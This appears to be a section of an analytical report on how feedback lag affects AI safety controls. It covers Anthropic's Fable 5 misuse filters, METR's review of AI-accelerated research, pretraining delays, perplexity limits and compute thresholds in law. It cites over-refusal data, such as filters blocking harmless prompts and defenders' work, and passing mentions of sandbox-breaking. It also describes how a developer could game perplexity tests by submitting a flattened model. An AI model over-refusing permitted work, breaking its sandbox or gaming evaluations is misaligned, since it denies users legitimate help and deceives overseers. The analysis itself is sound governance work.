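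The later changes made the filters less intrusive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the biology filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. This took until 59 days after launch. Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the September changes addressed a major complaint from developers. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 kept all of August's improvement, biology blocks are now at about 9 percent of their level at launch.

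These rates cannot be read as one series because some are per question, some are per session, and others give only the change from an earlier version. Outside tests also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that Anthropic can retune the filter at any time without changing the model.

When a filter blocks fewer requests, it may have become more accurate or merely more lenient. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a wider safety margin, because the model was better at hacking, but fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. A filter can have a wider margin and fewer false refusals if it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

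Checking this requires measuring both kinds of error. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured both in other Claude models by showing them biological sequences, some harmless and some encoding toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent of the toxins and 6.6 percent of the harmless ones. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Counting only refusals would have made Sonnet 5 look much safer.

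### Complaints arrive first

Complaints about Fable 5 began almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher whose sessions switched to a weaker model even when the only input was "hello". The article estimates that Claude has 18 to 30 million users, so even a low rate of false refusals produces many complaints.

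Users can complain about a filter only if they notice it. Fable 5 also had a filter that limited help with developing advanced AI, and at first Anthropic did not show users when it was active. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised the day after the launch and promised to make this filter visible.

Misuse that a filter misses is harder to see because the person responsible has good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, then deletes nearly all of it. If harm is discovered three months later, the records that could link it to a missed request will usually be gone.

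Suppose a company gives equal weight to each report about its filter. The filter wrongly refuses 100 harmless requests a week and misses 100 harmful ones, and both errors do equal damage. Users complain about half of the false refusals, but the company learns of only 2 percent of the misses. Each week, it loosens the filter by one step if complaints outnumber reports of misuse, and tightens it by one step if they don't. Each loosening reduces false refusals by 20 percent and increases misses by 25 percent.

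| Per week | At the start | Where the reports balance |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 100 | 20 |
| Complaints | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 500 |
| Reports of misuse | 2 | 10 |

Total errors rise from 200 to 520, but reports fall from 52 to 20, so the filter seems to the company to be improving.

If reports of misuse also arrive eight weeks late, the filter never settles. It keeps loosening until week 12, when it misses about 1,450 harmful requests a week. It then tightens until it misses about 195, and the cycle repeats every 18 weeks.

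Counting each report of misuse as 25 complaints would correct for the difference in visibility and, without the delay, keep both errors near 100. But a company rarely knows what share of misuse it detects. It can find weaknesses sooner by attacking its own filter. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding weaknesses, and in over 1,000 hours of testing they found no technique that unlocked a whole class of dangerous behavior. Such tests can miss methods that nobody thought to try.

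One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. If missing one harmful request is as bad as 100 false refusals, the best setting in the example wrongly blocks 1,000 requests a week and misses 10 harmful ones. This reasoning supports a wide safety margin even if the company can see every error.

### The cost to defenders and researchers

Critics of strict filters reply that false refusals also make the world less safe. Cybersecurity defenders look for the same vulnerabilities as attackers. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted routine work detecting and investigating attacks. Useful and dangerous research also overlap in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

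Filters can also interfere with unrelated work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cybersecurity filter interrupted tasks with no cybersecurity content.

False refusals and their effects can go unnoticed. A complaint shows that a filter blocked a request, but not that a company's software stayed vulnerable or that a laboratory lost a month. Users may also leave instead of complaining. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters. If the most frustrated users leave, complaints fall even though the filter has not improved.

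Giving vetted organisations separate access avoids some of this conflict, since one threshold no longer has to suit both a hospital's security team and an anonymous user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs. Business customers outside the cybersecurity program can still have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security. Vetting is slower and more selective than adjusting a filter, though, and may not help an independent researcher with no organisation to apply through.

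### Holding back a model until its filter is ready

In June, Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with broad filters rather than wait for a more precise biology filter, which it estimated would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

By November, Anthropic had made the opposite choice for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He announced a separate delay to training in the same essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

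The essay appeared three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with far fewer blocks. The two decisions are compatible, because a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. In the example above, suppose that a new model makes each missed request ten times as harmful. To keep the total harm the same, the filter would have to miss one request a week instead of ten. If the company only tightened the existing filter, false refusals would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. A more accurate filter could avoid most of that increase, which is a good reason to wait for one.

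A pause also removes the pressure that complaints create, since nobody can report a false refusal by a model they have never used. The losses to people who would have benefited from the model are then hard to see. Commercial pressure to release the model remains, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

Anthropic also restricted one frontier model inside the company, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls.

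## Limits on AI development tied to capability measurements

A filter limits what customers can do with a model, but the company can still use that model to build the next one. Some AI developers have therefore promised to limit development itself once tests show that their systems have reached a certain level of ability. These tests lag behind the research, and in November 2026 Anthropic tried to compensate by declaring that it had met one of its thresholds based on the progress it expected.

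### If a test shows it, then act

An if-then commitment names a capability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards a company will apply if a model has it. For example, if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might have to block requests for such help and protect the model from theft before releasing it. The test result is the feedback signal, and the delay is the time needed to run the test, interpret the result and put the safeguards in place.

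The weekly threshold rule made a small correction for every small error. An if-then commitment requires nothing below its threshold and a great deal above it. Capability also rarely falls, so it is unlikely to swing around a target. The main danger from delay is a single overshoot, in which development runs past the threshold before the safeguards take effect. Its size is roughly

overshoot = pace of progress × lag.

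If the pace doubles, so does the overshoot, even if the company tests as often as before.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It also set the tests to trigger below the dangerous level of capability, to leave a buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

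In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of those measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still measures capabilities against thresholds, but crossing one no longer commits it to a response as definite as a pause.

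### A threshold for the pace of research

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

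To double the pace of AI progress, researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the methods behind better models would have to improve two to three times as fast, because some progress comes from larger training runs. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so they would have to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas then get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Cotra stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

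| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report |
| August | Public report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR's staff examine internal data at Anthropic |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of about 2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a waiting period |

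In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). The next review came out 16 weeks after the July cut-off date. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in about 32.

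In that second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, and that the public report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

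The public wording was technically consistent with the private estimate, but it omitted what readers most needed to know, which was how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

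The index therefore cannot establish whether the pace has doubled. METR judged overall that it probably has, at least on well-specified tasks, drawing also on about 15 staff interviews and internal data about computing power, headcount and AI use. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

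METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for why Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in late 2025. It suggests that Anthropic may have got a one-time gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup.

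METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up. It argues that AI explains most of the present pace, but relies largely on redacted evidence, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two explanations. The difference affects the forecast because a one-time gain would not keep compounding.

The report also shows how forecasts can jump when evidence arrives all at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had been publishing estimates of when AI could replace a company's human researchers entirely. The forecaster who expected this soonest had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Five days after METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If the evidence had been published as it accumulated, their forecasts might have moved earlier and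 in smaller steps.

### Acting on expected progress

Anthropic filed three versions of its prospectus in 16 days. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model rather than the overall trend.

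The best argument for acting on a forecast is that measuring a change in pace takes time. Suppose a company's pace of progress starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 every month. The pace reaches 2 in month 10, but its average over the previous 12 months does not reach 2 until month 16. If review and a decision take four more months, the company acts in month 20, when the pace is 3. Between months 10 and 20, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 25 months at the original pace.

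Now suppose the company extends the trend in the 12-month average ten months ahead and starts its review when the forecast reaches 2. The review starts in month 9 and the company acts in month 13. It is still three months late, but the overshoot falls from 25 months' worth of progress to about six.

The same forecast fails if the acceleration is a one-time jump. If the pace jumps from 1 to 1.9 and stays there, the 12-month average climbs steadily for a year. The forecast passes 2 in month 4, and the company acts even though the pace never doubles. The derivative term in the weekly example had the same weakness, because it extended an old trend after its cause had gone.

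Whether to accept that risk depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If acting too late would do nine times as much harm as acting unnecessarily, it makes sense to act once the chance of a doubling exceeds 10 percent. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Some harms from acting late are also irreversible, as in the hysteresis described for cod. For example, a company cannot recall a stolen model.

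A forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The material that METR could not publish included Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The filing also doesn't specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when. If Anthropic slows down and the acceleration doesn't arrive, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown worked. A company could also avoid slowing down by repeatedly concluding that it does not yet expect to reach the threshold.

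Cotra's estimate suggests that tracking researchers' productivity could be a partial remedy. If researchers have to become about ten times as productive for the pace of progress to double, their productivity should change earlier and much more than benchmark trends. Self-reports are a biased measure, but a company could time the same research tasks with and without its newest model every few months.

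The declaration did not trigger a fixed response. Anthropic's plans for this situation include recording critical AI development activity, using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and improving its tests of safeguards. On 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications". In September, its chief executive had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up.

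### Six weeks and 14 days

In October, Anthropic seemed unwilling to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the company would give outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, but would otherwise pace itself only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced two unilateral measures, separate from the release pause tied to its filters.

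Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before pretraining began. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

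Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is much shorter than the delay because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start with better methods, and other developers do not stop. But lost time is a poor measure of whether the delay is worthwhile. If work done during the six weeks prevents the theft of a model, that benefit doesn't depend on when the next capability arrives.

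The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

In most of this report, delay makes a correction arrive too late. Here it works differently, because the loop it slows is one in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Suppose that capability x grows in proportion to the capability of the newest model that researchers may use, which is D days old:

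dx/dt = a x(t − D).

Growth at a steady rate r then requires r = a e^(−rD). A longer wait lowers r but never brings it to zero.

| Wait (days) | Doubling time in a slow loop (days) | Doubling time in a fast loop (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 30 |
| 14 | 190 | 39 |
| 60 | 218 | 60 |
| 90 | 235 | 72 |

A 14-day wait barely affects the slow loop but lengthens the fast loop's doubling time by nearly 30 percent. The wait restrains the loop more as the loop speeds up, which supports the comparison with a control rod. It also means that a short wait does little before a runaway has started.

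Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by this estimate even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

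Critics who want a full stop consider the measures far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares them to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls them a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

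These disagreements are mostly about how much time safety research needs. No capability test measures that, so a faster signal would not resolve them. The announcement does not seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news, although the company was promising to slow its own research.

### OpenAI's proposed limit and perplexity

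On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would rise over time, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and

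perplexity = e^(average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four options each time.

Perplexity is precise, takes little compute to measure, and is available throughout pretraining. It may also be available beforehand, because developers can estimate a large run's perplexity from smaller runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that prediction error falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply before training starts, which would remove most of the lag.

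Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or at operating a computer without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, so the capabilities it does not capture could keep growing.

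Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, gives one a probability of 90 percent, and that token is correct 90 percent of the time. The model's perplexity is 1.38. If its developer flattens the probabilities to 75 and 25 percent, perplexity rises to 1.49, but the model still ranks the same token first every time. The developer could submit the flattened version for testing and use the original. Inspectors could catch this particular trick, but only with access to the model.

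Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even small language models of the time predicted text better than people did. A limit set at human perplexity would have stopped models that could hardly write a working program. Choosing a limit would therefore require other tests to show which abilities go with which level of perplexity, and each new training method could change that relationship.

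So perplexity gives an earlier but biased signal. It might still be useful as an early warning for pretraining, alongside slower tests of the finished model.

### How quickly a law can change its threshold

Governments face a longer lag than companies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By contrast, AI models have gone within four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the coding at the leading AI developers.

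The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computing power used in training as a stand-in for capability. A developer knows this number before training begins, so the signal has almost no lag. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it. This rule also acts on a forecast, but officials can check the forecast against the developer's plans.

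A threshold based on computing power becomes a less reliable limit on capability as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model needs only an eighth as much to reach that ability and can fall well below the threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |
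| Who can change it | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | State legislature |
| Prompt for a change | Whenever the Commission finds it necessary | Annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, due from January 2027 |
| Time needed | Drafting and consultation, then normally three months for objections, extendable to six | About a year, if a change moves as fast as SB 53 did |

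SB 53 entered the legislature in January 2025, became law that September and took effect in January 2026. If legislators acted just as quickly on the first recommendations, new definitions would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority. A developer working at 1.9 times the old pace makes about 23 months' worth of progress in a year, so even a prompt amendment would arrive late.

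The Commission can also classify a single model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk without changing the general threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but must wait at least six months after the decision.

### Revisable rules and fixed limits

Supporters of frequent revision can point out that the original numbers quickly go out of date. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in 2023, before developers had begun large-scale training for reasoning. A fixed threshold will, over time, cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Regular revision also lets regulators learn from incidents and from assessments like METR's, if they see the evidence. A regulator who read only the public version of the August report would have learned that the acceleration was below 2, and might have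 waited.

The argument for fixed limits is that people revise rules when the rules become burdensome. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, less than nine months before it declared the research threshold met. It had a serious reason, since a pause by one company may achieve little. But a commitment that a company can withdraw before it applies gives the public little protection. Competitors can also verify a fixed limit more easily, which matters if each will slow down only when the others do.

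The two arguments concern different parts of the rule. Measures of capability need frequent revision because training methods change, while the response to a dangerous result can be settled in advance. When a measure changes, developers could report results under both the old and new versions for a year, so that outsiders could tell a change in capability from a change in the test. It would also help if someone other than the developer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR came close to that role at Anthropic. It could state its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence it could publish.
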